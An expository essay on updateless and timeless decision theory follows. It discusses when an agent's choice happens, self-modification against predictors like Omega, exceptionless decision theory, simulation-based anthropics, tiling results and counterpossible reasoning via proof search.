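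The 2014 thread that produced the preprocessing argument also discussed whether UDT has to determine its entire policy at once. One participant disputed the claim that an updateless agent doesn't need to compute anything in advance. They argued that the agent cannot solve Newcomb's problem by considering only the boxes in front of it, because other beings might respond to whether it takes one box. It also cannot solve Newcomb's problem separately from counterfactual mugging, because some being might reward a particular combination of the two responses. The participant conceded that an agent might be able to prove one entry of its policy without finding the rest, but thought this would be extremely hard.

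The reply was that the policy is conceptually a single object, but the agent does not have to compute all of it at the beginning of time. It only needs to prove what the policy prescribes for its present situation, and it can do that when it is asked to act. Like any real program, it would also have to approximate, for instance by ignoring beings that reward odd combinations, because such beings are much rarer than ordinary problems.

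How safe that approximation is depends on the probabilities and payoffs. Paying in counterfactual mugging gains $4,950 on average. Suppose the agent thinks a mugging is a thousand times as likely as a being that rewards agents who both one-box in Newcomb's problem and refuse to pay in the mugging. The reward would have to exceed $4.95 million for refusing to be the better policy.

The two participants meant different things by "at once". The objector was right that the entries of a policy can depend on one another, as the two-copy game also shows, so an agent may have to consider them together. But the agent doesn't have to consider them in advance, because a program can do so after the request arrives.

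Timing does affect the result if the calculation is not repeatable. Suppose an agent breaks the tie between S3 and S4 by tossing a coin. If it does so before Omega copies it, both copies carry the same table and get 20. If each copy runs its own search and tosses its own coin, half the time they select different policies and their answers match, so their average payoff falls to 10. Dai suggested that an agent in the urn problem could approximate the best policy by trying random ones. In the two-copy game, this method would fail in the same way unless both copies used the same random numbers.

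McAllister adds that an algorithm needs no further expected-utility calculations as long as it remembers f*. A program could therefore run the full search when its first input arrives and store the result. If choosing means comparing alternatives, that program chooses at that point and only looks up its answers afterward. UDT1.1 does not specify whether the first input comes before or after Omega's scan.

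## Rewriting one's code beforehand compared with deciding when asked

Opponents of the preprocessing argument replied that it describes a CDT agent modifying itself, whereas UDT is for agents that may never get the chance to do so. We can test this reply by changing the order of the rewriting and the scan.

### Two orders of events

Suppose an agent can rewrite its code only once, at noon, and faces Newcomb's boxes at 2 pm. Omega predicts perfectly, and the agent knows when Omega scans it. For now, suppose also that the agent is certain it is not a simulation.

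If Omega scans at 1 pm, the CDT agent installs a one-boxing rule at noon, as in the three-step account. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines people who can make resolutions that they cannot later reconsider, and points out that every decision theory favours resolving, before the predictor's examination, to take one box. The UDT agent also takes one box, but it doesn't need to change anything at noon.

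If Omega instead scans at 11 am, nothing the CDT agent does at noon can change the contents, so its usual argument for taking both boxes also applies to its choice of rule. It therefore remains a two-boxer for this prediction, and Omega, having foreseen this, left the box empty. The UDT agent's program was already going to one-box at 2 pm, so Omega filled its box.

| Order of events | Self-modifying CDT agent | UDT agent |
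|---|---|---|
| Chance to rewrite, then scan | One box, $1,000,000 | One box, $1,000,000 |
| Scan, then chance to rewrite | Two boxes, $1,000 | One box, $1,000,000 |
| No chance to rewrite | Two boxes, $1,000 | One box, $1,000,000 |

Even if Omega could see at 11 am that a CDT agent was going to rewrite itself at noon, the agent does not treat this as a reason to rewrite itself, because its rewriting does not cause what Omega saw. An agent that took this link into account would already be willing to take one box without rewriting itself.

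Yudkowsky uses advance commitment to distinguish Newcomb's problem from a variant of the smoking case in which a gene replaces the lesion. Resolving to abstain doesn't change an agent's genes, so a CDT agent has no reason to do it, however early it gets the chance. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent choosing at noon treats the 11 am scan as it would treat the gene, as something its choice can't affect.

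Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, combine the two cases by supposing that the predictor reads the agent's genes at birth. A CDT agent that considers the problem at any time after that will still plan to take both boxes. One can imagine it comparing possible genes and choosing its own before it was born, but no real agent ever does this.

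The program that a CDT agent writes to replace itself is called "son of CDT". According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry on a reference site, this program takes account of logical links between its actions and other events, but only when those events are causal consequences of its creation. UDT has no such restriction. The two therefore choose differently when a payoff depends on a prediction or copy of the agent made too early for the rewrite to influence.

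The same applies to copies. In the mirror token trade, a CDT agent that expects someone to copy its new code at 1 pm will install a rule to give the token away, and each copy will end up with $200. If someone copied the agent at 11 am, both copies will write rules to keep their tokens, and each will end up with $100. Any programs that a son of CDT writes will have the same cut-off date, because the son of CDT sees no benefit in changing the date.

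The CDT agent's failure in the second timeline also depends on its ability to write exceptions. Suppose it can install only a single rule for all Newcomb problems, and it thinks there is a probability r that it will face another one with a later scan. By its causal reasoning, a one-boxing rule loses $1,000 on the old problem and gains $999,000 on the new one if it arises. It will install the rule if r exceeds 1,000/999,000, or about 0.1 percent. Omega will have foreseen this at 11 am and filled the box, so the agent will also get the million from the old problem. An agent that can tell the two problems apart will write an exception for the old one and so get $999,000 less from it.

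Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as though it controlled the output of the computation it implements, wherever that computation runs. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he writes that an agent using causal decision theory modifies itself to use a "crippled and inelegant" form of TDT, and he calls precommitment an expensive second-best.

The reply to the preprocessing argument is therefore correct about behaviour. In the three-step account, the agent rewrites its code before the scan, and in that case the two kinds of agent act the same way. The account cannot explain why a UDT agent takes one box when the scan came first. But somebody wrote the UDT agent's program, perhaps long before 11 am, and a supporter of the preprocessing view could say that this person made the choice.

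### A table the creator never wrote

Dai explored something close to this idea in the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He imagined Omega asking two people to each design a program. The programs face problems such as Newcomb's and counterfactual mugging, then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against each other without seeing each other's code. Each designer receives their program's total score.

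A prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as the token trade, with "cooperate" for giving and "defect" for keeping. Suppose each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. A player who treats the other's move as independent of their own expects to gain 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

Dai did not think it irrational for human players to defect in such a game. Players who would defect should also want their programs to defect, even if that meant adding an exception to an updateless algorithm. Dai disliked exceptions, so he looked for a single rule that needed none. He called the result exceptionless decision theory, or XDT, and a reader nicknamed it "pass the buck". Under XDT, the program returns whatever its creator would have put in an ideal lookup table. The creator would fill in this table using the decision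 theory, prior, preferences and memories they had when writing the program.

Dai conjectured that if the creator follows TDT, an XDT program is equivalent to a TDT program. If the creator follows CDT, he expected the program to one-box in Newcomb's problem, because an entry of "take one box" causes a later predictor to fill the box, but to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because an entry of "cooperate" does not cause the other program to cooperate. He also thought this program would be reflectively consistent, meaning it would not choose to replace its own decision theory.

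A critic objected that real creators think with brains rather than run decision theories, and that how a creator reasons doesn't show how to design an agent well. Dai answered that one AI can create another, and that he was exploring the idea's implications rather than recommending it.

Another reader asked what would happen if Omega began a counterfactual mugging before the creator started coding, and only the program later found out. The answer depends on how far Omega has got:

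- If Omega has tossed the coin but not yet made its prediction, the ideal entry is "pay". The creator does not know how the coin landed, and the entry will influence the prediction.
- If Omega has also made its prediction, a CDT creator would enter "refuse". The entry can no longer bring in the $10,000, and "pay" loses $100 if the coin landed on the losing side.

Dai accepted that the program would refuse in the second case. That case has the same structure as the 11 am scan, except that writing the program takes the place of the noon rewrite.

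The reader also wondered what would happen if the creator, R, had its own creator, Q. Suppose both follow CDT, and Omega made its prediction after Q wrote R but before R wrote the program. Q would put "pay" in its table, while R would put "refuse". The reader's intuition was that the program's decision should not depend on which earlier stage we label the creator, since a program also creates its own later states. This is a serious problem for crediting the choice to the creator, because XDT gives no reason to stop at R rather than go back to Q.

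It is also hard to see how R could have chosen the response to a mugging R had never heard of. R supplies the standards for judging the options, but the program is the first to compare them. If choosing means comparing alternatives, which is a premise of the preprocessing argument, then the program chooses on R's behalf.

Dai said that in the prisoner's dilemma, the human designers were the real players and the programs merely carried out their strategies. This is plausible if each designer has considered the game and decided to defect.

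His main opponent in the thread denied that the designers' decisions were independent. Dai had used a single argument to conclude that every designer would defect, which suggests that their decisions are logically linked even though none causes another. The opponent thought a TDT program could estimate the strength of this link better than its programmer could. If a is the probability that the other program cooperates when this one does, and b is the probability that it cooperates when this one defects, then cooperating is worth 5a and defecting 5b + 1. A TDT program should therefore cooperate if a exceeds b by more than 0.2. On this view, the decision remains open until the program makes its estimate.

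Dai replied with the case of a designer whose brain lesion makes him unconsciously choose defection without harming his programming skills. If everyone else's program cooperates, his gets 6 each time and its opponent gets 0. One answer was that this designer is merely lucky. Others cannot copy his success by deliberately giving themselves lesions, because that would be a decision to defect, and similar designers would make the same decision.

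Dai acknowledged a drawback of his proposal. If other players cannot tell an XDT program from a TDT program, the XDT program does at least as well as a TDT program in the same world. But a world full of XDT programs does worse than a world full of TDT programs. With the payoffs above and CDT creators, each program would get 1 in the XDT world and 5 in the TDT world.

Agents that use timeless decision theory (TDT) can also gain from choosing early. A comment under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes a game in which a creator submits a program to play against TDT programs supplied by Omega. Omega's programs know what the creator submitted, but each assigns a 50% chance to facing another of Omega's programs.

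Suppose the creator submits a CDT program, which always defects. A TDT program expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 if it cooperates. If it defects, any TDT opponent will too, and it gets 1. So it cooperates, and the CDT program gets 6. A submitted TDT program would have cooperated and got 5. Even a creator who follows TDT should therefore submit the CDT program.

The reply was that TDT covers simpler problems, in which Omega responds directly to what the agent does. Omega's programs might also adopt a policy of defecting whenever someone submits a CDT program, which would reduce the CDT program's score to 1. But it is unclear why the creator should give in to their policy rather than the programs giving in to the creator's submission. The reply conceded that who acts first in such cases was an open problem.

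### Deciding inside the prediction

A CDT agent can also reach the updateless answer without rewriting its code early or having a suitable creator, but only if it allows that it might be a simulation. Neal used the same possibility to defend one-boxing against a predictor that runs detailed simulations.

Cooper and colleagues begin with an agent that thinks it equally likely to be the real participant or Omega's simulation. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is real, so it is better by

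0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

An agent that cares about the money the real participant will receive should take one box if it thinks there is more than about a 0.1 percent chance that it is the simulation.

When the predictor is imperfect, the agent has to decide how to assign these probabilities. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that is right 75 percent of the time. It flips a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. Judged in advance, one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000.

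There is one decision if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. "Halfing" keeps the probability of tails at one half and divides it equally between the real agent and the simulation, so the agent thinks it has a 1/4 chance of being simulated. "Thirding" assigns probability in proportion to the expected number of agents in each position, which makes the chance 1/3.

Thirding and halfing both favor taking one box here, but they disagree if the large prize is only $2,500. Calculated in advance, one-boxing is then worth $1,875 and two-boxing $1,625. Under thirding, one-boxing has an expected gain of about $833 and an expected loss of about $667, so the agent takes one box. Under halfing, the expected gain is $625 and the expected loss is $750, so the agent takes both. Thirding agrees with the policy calculation because it counts every point at which the agent's decision has an effect,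 weighted by how often it occurs.

To find out how far this method extends, Cooper and colleagues define a dependence function, which maps each possible set of action probabilities for the agent to the action probabilities of some other part of the world. They then look for beliefs under which the policy that is best in advance is also acceptable to a CDT agent, meaning that an agent that expects to follow it sees no causal advantage in acting differently.

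| Dependence function | Result |
|---|---|
| A polynomial with non-negative coefficients | A finite number of simulations can reproduce the dependence exactly, and the best policy is acceptable |
| Continuous | Simulations can approximate the dependence ever more closely, and some sequence of acceptable policies approaches the best ones |
| Differentiable | The best policy is acceptable if the agent's beliefs correctly reflect the effects of small changes to its policy |
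| Discontinuous | In at least one problem, no beliefs that meet two modest conditions make the best policy acceptable |

For differentiable functions, Cooper and colleagues also give a method that doesn't use simulations. It weights the agent's credence in being each dependent part of the world by how strongly that part responds to changes in the agent's policy.

The results show that the best policy is acceptable, but not that the agent will settle on it. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora. Theodora has to choose twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects, and 0 if only Theodora defects.

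If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Dorothea can treat Theodora as someone who runs three simulations of her, then follows the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite otherwise. Six simulated Dorotheas and one real one then face the choice, so Dorothea thinks she has a 1/7 chance of being the real one.

Three policies are acceptable to her. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best policy and gives her about 2.19 on average. Never cooperating gives her about 2.08. Cooperating with probability 0.36 gives her about 1.68, the worst result of any policy. A CDT agent that expects to follow this last policy has no causal reason to leave it, because cooperating and defecting look equally good. An agent that compares whole policies would cooperate with probability 0.88.

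A dependence function is discontinuous if an arbitrarily small change in the agent's policy can make the response jump. For example, a predictor might fill the box only if the agent's probability of one-boxing is at least 0.9. For their negative result, Cooper and colleagues require the agent to give some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, and to regard its action as making the copy more likely to act the same way. They also require it to give no credence to being in a situation that had no chance of arising. The method can also fail if the copies don't randomise independently each time they act.

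This approach changes the result of the 11 am scan. If Omega scans the agent by running it on the 2 pm problem, a CDT agent that thinks it may be inside Omega's computer at 11 am will take one box and get the million. It decides when it sees the boxes, without having committed itself beforehand.

The argument is weaker if Omega proves what the agent will do without simulating it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is sure to act as it does, even a prediction. This requires a much more controversial view of what the agent could be. They also note that their CDT agent thinks it controls either the real act or the prediction, depending on where it is, while an agent following a theory such as TDT chooses as though it controlled both at once.

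### When an agent has no reason to rewrite itself

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent would leave its later decisions alone. They say an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that self's decision. An agent's properties "tile" if they persist because its earlier selves trust its later ones. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent does not trust its later self, because at noon it would want to change what it will do at 2 pm.

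Demski and colleagues prove that UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself if expected payoff depends only on outward behaviour, an assumption they call policy fairness. For any policy that includes self-modification, one can construct a second policy that produces the same outward behaviour without it. Under policy fairness, the two policies have the same expected payoff.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent could take one box at 2 pm either after rewriting itself at noon or with its code unchanged. Omega rewards both equally. The theorem rules out only a strict preference for rewriting, so an updateless agent may store its answer early if that is convenient, but it doesn't need to do so to get the million.

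The game with submitted programs shows what the fairness assumption excludes. Suppose an agent runs the same algorithm as Omega's programs and plays in person. If it decides to defect, they decide to defect too, and it gets 1. If it rewrites itself to defect and they cannot rewrite themselves, they cooperate and it gets 6. The agent defects either way, but its payoff depends on whether it rewrote itself, so it has a reason to do so.

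Demski and colleagues find the UDT1.1 theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation selects the whole policy, so the agent has no separate later decision to trust. They say this is true even if the program repeats the calculation at every decision. They want results that apply when an agent cannot predict exactly what its later self will do, a situation they consider more realistic for powerful agents.

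UDT1 is more promising in this respect because it chooses one response at a time. But it can fail to coordinate with itself, as in the two-copy game, which would give it a reason to turn itself into a UDT1.1 agent.

Demski and colleagues prove that UDT1 never strictly prefers to modify itself if it expects no such failures and several other assumptions hold. Each self-modification may change only one response and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must know that its later self will follow UDT1, but it need not know which action this will produce. It must also value the later action at least as highly as it would if it knew what the action would be. They regard this last assumption as rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

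They deliberately leave time and causality out of the formalism, in keeping with the spirit of UDT. Nothing in it marks one entry of a policy as earlier than another, so the rule that an agent can modify only its future behaviour has to come from each problem's description. Some of this ordering returns indirectly, because they allow only problems in which a chain of self-modifications leads to one definite policy. This excludes endless loops and cases where the result depends on which modification takes effect first. They are not convinced that this is the best approach, partly because it requires every self-modification to be certain to work.

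The formalism does not represent time, so the UDT1.1 theorem applies equally to an agent that ranks its policies at noon and one that ranks them at 2 pm.

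## What there is to choose when the code is already fixed

An updateless agent can win the million without rewriting itself, so when it faces the boxes at 2 pm it is still running its original code. That code allows only one output for that input. If the agent is nevertheless choosing, it must treat something as undecided. This could be its source code, its policy, or the output of the computation it is running.

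### Code, policy and output

| Object of choice | What varies between the options | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The whole program text, including how it reasons and how long it takes | The rest of the world, including any existing copy or scan of the old text |
| Policy | The mapping from inputs to outputs | The prior, the preferences and the rest of the world program |
| Output of the existing computation | The value it returns on the present input | The program text and the input |

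Adding a line that never runs changes a program's source code but not its policy. The agent in the coin example therefore has an unlimited number of possible source codes but only four policies. UDT1.1 compares policies, while UDT1 compares outputs.

The advice can reverse depending on whether we vary the agent's code or its output. In the mirror token trade, suppose the agent replaces its code with a program that gives the token away, but only after the organiser has copied the original. The copy still runs the old code, so if that code keeps the token, the agent ends up with nothing and the copy with $300. If we instead change what the shared program returns, both players give their tokens away and each gets $200. So a theory that recommends giving the token away even after the agent has been copied cannot be treating new source code as the option.

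In the 2014 discussion under So8res's essay, a CDT supporter argued that CDT agents pick from a set of actions, whereas TDT and UDT agents seem to pick their own source code. The supporter objected that this does not match how choosing feels and that it looks circular, since the code would be picking itself. One participant replied that TDT and UDT agents choose only a strategy, and that the theories differ from CDT in how the agent works out what would happen under each option. The supporter then asked how cooperating because a copy must do the same differs from choosing one's code. Another participant answered that the existing code makes both agents act as they do, and that the agent only runs it.

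Saying that the agent chooses its strategy rather than its code answers the objection that the program writes itself. But fixed code also fixes the strategy, so it is no easier to see how the agent could choose its strategy than how it could choose its code.

Another comment in the thread objected to comparing how CDT and TDT agents fare against copies of themselves, because the two agents then face different opponents. Suppose instead that the opponent runs some fixed code X and believes that you run it too. If X is TDT, a TDT agent gets $200 and a CDT agent gets $300. If X is CDT, both get $100, so the CDT agent does at least as well in both cases. Changing one player's code while holding the other's fixed suits a creator submitting a program to play against known opponents, but it doesn't help an agent that already has a copy and knows that the copy will return the same output it does.

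### Programs that describe themselves

The appeal to Kleene's recursion theorem was an attempt to remove the circularity. Suppose a designer writes a procedure Q that takes a program text and an input. The theorem guarantees that there is a program p such that, for every input x,

p(x) = Q(p, x).

The program p behaves as Q would if given p's source code. The designer can therefore write instructions that refer to "my source code" without nesting copies of it endlessly. The usual construction, called a quine, stores a template of the program and instructions for inserting the template into itself, which reproduces the full source code.

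Now let Q contain the diagram with gaps for the agent's code, and a table f that lists a response to each input. Each table has a self-describing program p_f, and these programs can share everything except the table. The coin example has four such programs, one for each policy, so picking the best program from this set is the same as picking the best policy.

The commenter who proposed this called it an incomplete understanding, and it does leave a gap. Suppose p_f's table prescribes taking both boxes, but p_f studies its diagram and finds that the one-boxing table does better. If it ignores this result, the analysis served no purpose. If it acts on the result and takes one box, its policy was one-boxing all along, regardless of its table. The commenter had the program rewrite its table, which brings back the preprocessing step. If the program doesn't rewrite anything, its policy is whatever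 its analysis leads it to do, and the only thing left for the analysis to determine is the program's output.

### Controlling a logical output

In Yudkowsky's TDT, the agent chooses that output. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* uses another pair of linked calculators, both set to compute 123 × 456. Once the starting state of each machine is known, a standard causal diagram treats any remaining uncertainty about the two displays as independent, although seeing one display reveals the other. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the product, with an arrow to each display.

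He does the same for the agent. Its decision computation gets a node, with arrows to the agent's act and to every other event that depends on the result. The agent then picks the action A that maximises

the sum, over all outcomes O, of U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe).

The symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would be so". The agent evaluates it by surgery on the diagram, as in CDT, but sets the computation's result instead of the physical act. In Newcomb's problem, setting the result to "one box" sets both the prediction and the act, so the payoff is $1,000,000. Setting it to "two boxes" gives $1,000.

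The starting state of the computation stays fixed. Yudkowsky links this to an ordinary view of responsibility, in which upbringing and education determine who is making a decision, but the decision is up to that person.

The added node has no date, just as the product of 123 and 456 did not become 56,088 at some moment, although each calculator displays it at a particular time. A theory in which the agent chooses a logical output therefore assigns no time to the choice, but we can still ask when a machine runs the computation.

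Nesov reached a similar position by looking at world programs. In a usual control problem, he writes in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), there is a variable that the controller can set. A world program for Newcomb's problem has no such variable. It takes no input, and anyone could replace each call to the agent with the agent's code, which would leave a fixed text with a fixed result. Nesov calls this a constant program. One of his examples works like this, with 1 for taking one box and 2 for taking both:

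```
world2():
    opaque = 0 if agent2() == 2, otherwise 1000000
    extra  = 1000 if agent() == 2, otherwise 0
    return opaque + extra
```

Here agent2 is the predictor's program. The agent knows that agent2 returns the same output as agent, but the two programs' code may look nothing alike. An agent that searched world2 for its own code would find it only in the line for the extra $1,000 and would overlook the opaque box. In another version, Nesov passes the agent's action to the world program as an explicit parameter and leaves agent2 inside. The problem is the same, but the agent may wrongly think that it controls nothing except the parameter. He recommends removing the parameter and having the agent work out from the code which parts of the world depend on its decision.

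The result of world2 is determined from the start, but the agent may be unable to work out what it is. The agent usually can't infer whether agent() equals 1 either, but it can make agent() equal 1 by returning 1. If it knows what follows from each possible output, it settles the result of world2 by choosing its output. Nesov calls this ambient control, because the agent affects the world through every pattern that depends on its decision rather than from a single location.

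According to comments under Nesov's sequel, *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, the agent's options are instructions it can carry out, namely "return 1" and "return 2". "Do what agent() returns" is not an option, because it doesn't tell the agent what to do. The agent compares the two options, only one of which will turn out to equal agent().

### Which calls vary together

Dai's world programs call S for both the prediction and the act. A critic on LessWrong asked what justifies using S for both. Two computations can run on different hardware, use different methods and agree only on some inputs, so it is not obvious when they count as the same. The critic feared that UDT1 begs the question, because whoever writes the world program has already decided what depends on the agent's choice, which the decision theory was supposed to determine.

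The critic's example was a variant of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but world2 shows the difficulty just as well. Suppose we treat agent2 as a separate constant, so that its output stays the same when we imagine agent returning something else:

| Output of agent2 | Payoff if agent returns 1 | Payoff if agent returns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $1,000 |

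If agent2's output is held fixed, returning 2 pays $1,000 more in both rows, so the agent takes both boxes. If the two outputs vary together, only the $1,000,000 and $1,000 cells remain, and the agent takes one box. Both readings describe the same physical events and give the same payoff for the output that the agent actually returns, since agent2 returns the same output. They differ only in the payoff they give for the output that the agent does not return.

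Dai answered that S is a specific piece of code, not a variable. A real UDT1 agent would consider all possible world programs and use its inputs to find out which ones call it. In the standard examples, we assume that Omega has given the agent good reason to trust its description of the problem. Another participant thought that the world program is part of the problem statement, so if two translations give different payoffs for some combination of outputs, the problem was underspecified. The critic replied that the physical story was complete, and that the solution has to supply the missing account of what would follow from a different decision.

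The critic's argument is more convincing, since CDT's defenders and opponents agree about what physically happens and still disagree about how many boxes to take. Nesov's proposal is a stronger answer because it makes the agent derive the dependence. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) sketches how this might work. A module called the Correlator compares the code of two functions and searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that they return the same value. Whether agent2 varies with agent then depends on their code. If Omega had examined somebody else's program, the agent might find no link and take both boxes.

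But a causal theorist can accept a proof that agent and agent2 return the same value and still hold agent2 fixed while imagining a different act. The proof doesn't show that we should keep the outputs matched when we suppose that one of them is different. Yudkowsky also admits that TDT has no complete method for drawing the diagram when computations are only partly correlated, or when one reasons about another without simulating it.

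A comment under Nesov's sequel suggests writing the world as a function of X, where X ranges over possible agents. The program finds the best X and returns what that agent would return. The options then seem to be whole agents, but someone still has to decide which parts of the world program X replaces. The best X takes both boxes if X replaces only the call to agent in world2, but takes one box if X also replaces agent2.

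### The person and the algorithm

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends preserving the match with a case about two copies of an AI. Someone copies a deterministic AI and later puts the two copies in identical rooms far apart. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. Whatever one writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too. Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy for either to take the $1,000, since one cannot take it while the other sends the $1,000,000.

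The AI's state on Monday already determined what it would output when run forward to Friday. If the AI cooperates on Friday, Monday's state was always going to lead to cooperation. Carlsmith concludes that the AI controls something about the past but does not change it, since Monday was never one way and then another. An untouched copy of Monday's state, run after the decision with the same inputs, would give the same result. He adds that in a deterministic world we cannot change the future in that sense either.

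In notes to Carlsmith, Soares traced the air of magic to the assumption that "you" refers to a single physical copy. He thinks that if two copies are exactly alike, there is no further fact about which one is you. He also distinguished a person from the much smaller algorithm that makes a particular decision. He imagined Omega's little sister, Omicron, who cannot predict what you would draw on a whiteboard but can easily tell whether you will one-box, because she has examined only your decision algorithm. According to Soares, the algorithm controls what happens after each place where it runs, including in Omicron's reasoning, so the box was filled because of the algorithm and not because of the whole person who arrived later.

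He compared this to two people with calculators. One checks whether 7 divides 1,331 and uses the answer to place a bet. The other later tests whether 1,331 is prime, which includes the same check. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the bet.

Carlsmith asked whether a person controls the output of their own algorithm. Soares replied that the algorithm controls his output, and that he could not make it choose two boxes however hard he tried. He allowed that someone still wavering between decision theories puts much more of themselves into the computation, so it makes little difference whether we say the person or the algorithm is in control. Carlsmith thought Soares's way of talking was coherent but suspected their remaining disagreement was about words.

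The time of the choice depends on whether we say the person or the algorithm makes it. If Omega simulates the agent at 11 am and the agent faces the boxes at 2 pm, the person chooses at 2 pm, but the algorithm runs at both times. Soares also counts accurate reasoning about an algorithm's result as an instance of that algorithm. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that choosing means comparing options, because Omega might prove that the agent will one-box without itself comparing the two options.

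A comment on Carlsmith's essay gives a reason to credit the choice to the algorithm. Imagine five rooms, numbered 1 to 5 on the outside, each of which may hold a copy of the same agent. Every copy writes the same whole number on a blackboard, and a room is occupied only if its number is within 1 of the number written. If the algorithm writes 3, copies occupy rooms 2, 3 and 4. If it writes 7, there are no copies. The algorithm's output therefore determines whether there are any occupants, which an occupant could hardly do.

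### Whether a determined output can be a choice

The CDT supporter had a deeper worry. If an agent simply runs its code and returns the result, nothing seems to be chosen, and decision theory has no purpose. Another participant in the So8res thread developed this into an argument about a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with the same source code. Each agent knows that the following propositions are either all true or all false:

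1. "I was programmed to cooperate."
2. The other agent has a program that cooperates.
3. I will cooperate.
4. We will both end up cooperating.

The agent wants mutual cooperation, so it wants all of these statements to be true. If it can choose to make "I will cooperate" true, it seems equally able to choose how its programmers wrote it and its opponent, which are facts about the past. The participant concluded that either the agent can choose such facts or it does not control whether it cooperates.

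The argument assumes that anyone who controls whether one proposition is true also controls the truth of every proposition they know to have the same truth value. Carlsmith accepts something like this, along with the consequence that we have a kind of control over the past. A compatibilist, who holds that a determined act can still be free, can instead reject the assumption. Each agent cooperates as a result of evaluating its options, and both agents run the same evaluation, but those evaluations did not produce the agents' programs. On this account, the agents' cooperation is up to their shared algorithm, but their programming is not.

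This problem arises even without copies or predictors, though they make it more vivid. A CDT program on a deterministic computer also has only one possible output for each input. *Decision and foreknowledge* (Gallow 2022) presents CDT as a theory of choosing among available acts, while assuming that facts about the future are as fixed as facts about the past. That assumption is weaker than determinism, since a fact about tomorrow could be fixed without today's events determining it. But the paper does show that a causal theorist need not treat the future as open.

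The compatibilists in the thread take the choice to be the comparison of options that happens while the code runs. A deterministic agent still needs a procedure to get from its inputs to an act, and decision theories are rival proposals for that procedure. A comment on Carlsmith's essay gives the example of a chess program, whose move is predetermined but whose analysis of the board is still useful because it is how the program arrives at the move.

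One participant added that the evaluation must determine the act. By this standard, a program doesn't choose if it compares one-boxing with two-boxing and then prints a stored answer regardless of the result.

The program also needs some sense in which it "could" return an output that its code rules out. Slepnev, whose model of Newcomb's problem Nesov adapted, proposed one in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). He warned that it works only for an agent's own actions, and that an agent using it to reason about another agent would fail miserably.

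Someone who thinks determined acts cannot be choices gains nothing by moving the choice to before Omega's prediction, because the regress objection applies again.

On the compatibilist reply, the time of the choice depends on when the program makes its comparison. A UDT1 agent makes it at 2 pm, when it sees the boxes. But if Omega predicted the agent by running its code at 11 am, the program also made the same comparison then, on Omega's computer.

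## How a program can evaluate actions it will not take

To compare one-boxing with two-boxing at 2 pm, the program has to work out what each would lead to, although its code allows only one of them. If it one-boxes, then "this program returns 'two boxes' on this input" is false in the same way as "7 is an even number". A conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible is called a counterpossible.

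Ordinary logic can't distinguish true counterpossibles from false ones, because anything follows from a contradiction. If the program one-boxes, "if it two-boxes, it gets $1,000" is true, but so is "if it two-boxes, it gets a billion dollars". Conditional probability fails too, because calculating the expected utility given two-boxing involves dividing by the probability of two-boxing, which is zero for an agent that is certain it will one-box.

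People seem able to reason from impossible assumptions. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, roughly the claim that every puzzle whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. If P equaled NP, the encryption that protects the internet would fail. That conditional would still seem correct even after someone proved that P does not equal NP. The paper discusses two ways to make such reasoning precise enough for a decision theory, one using graphs and the other using proofs.

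### Changing a node in a graph

The graphical approach resembles Yudkowsky's diagrams. The agent sets the node for its own computation to each available action in turn and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Against an exact copy, the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If the opponent copies the agent only 80 percent of the time and otherwise does the opposite, the graph needs another node to represent the randomness. The expected payoff is then 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting.

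The calculation is easy once someone has drawn the graph, but Soares and Fallenstein know of no general method for drawing it. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm inside a physical process, even if the opponent's code is in another programming language or deliberately obscured. It would also need to know which other nodes change with its own, which is unclear when another program uses only a rough model of the agent.

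### Searching for proofs

The other approach avoids drawing a graph. The world program already contains the agent, so a proof about what the world program returns will take account of every place where the agent's output matters. The agent looks for such proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. In outline, the algorithm is:

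```
agent():
    for each outcome u, from best to worst:
        for each action a:
            if PA proves "agent() = a implies world() = u":
                return a
    return the first action on the list
```

In Newcomb's problem, the conceivable outcomes are $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. The agent starts with $1,001,000 and finds no proof that either action leads to it. It then tries $1,000,000 and considers one-boxing. The world program calls agent() once to fill the opaque box and again to determine the agent's action, so PA can prove that "one box" implies $1,000,000. The agent finds this proof and takes one box.

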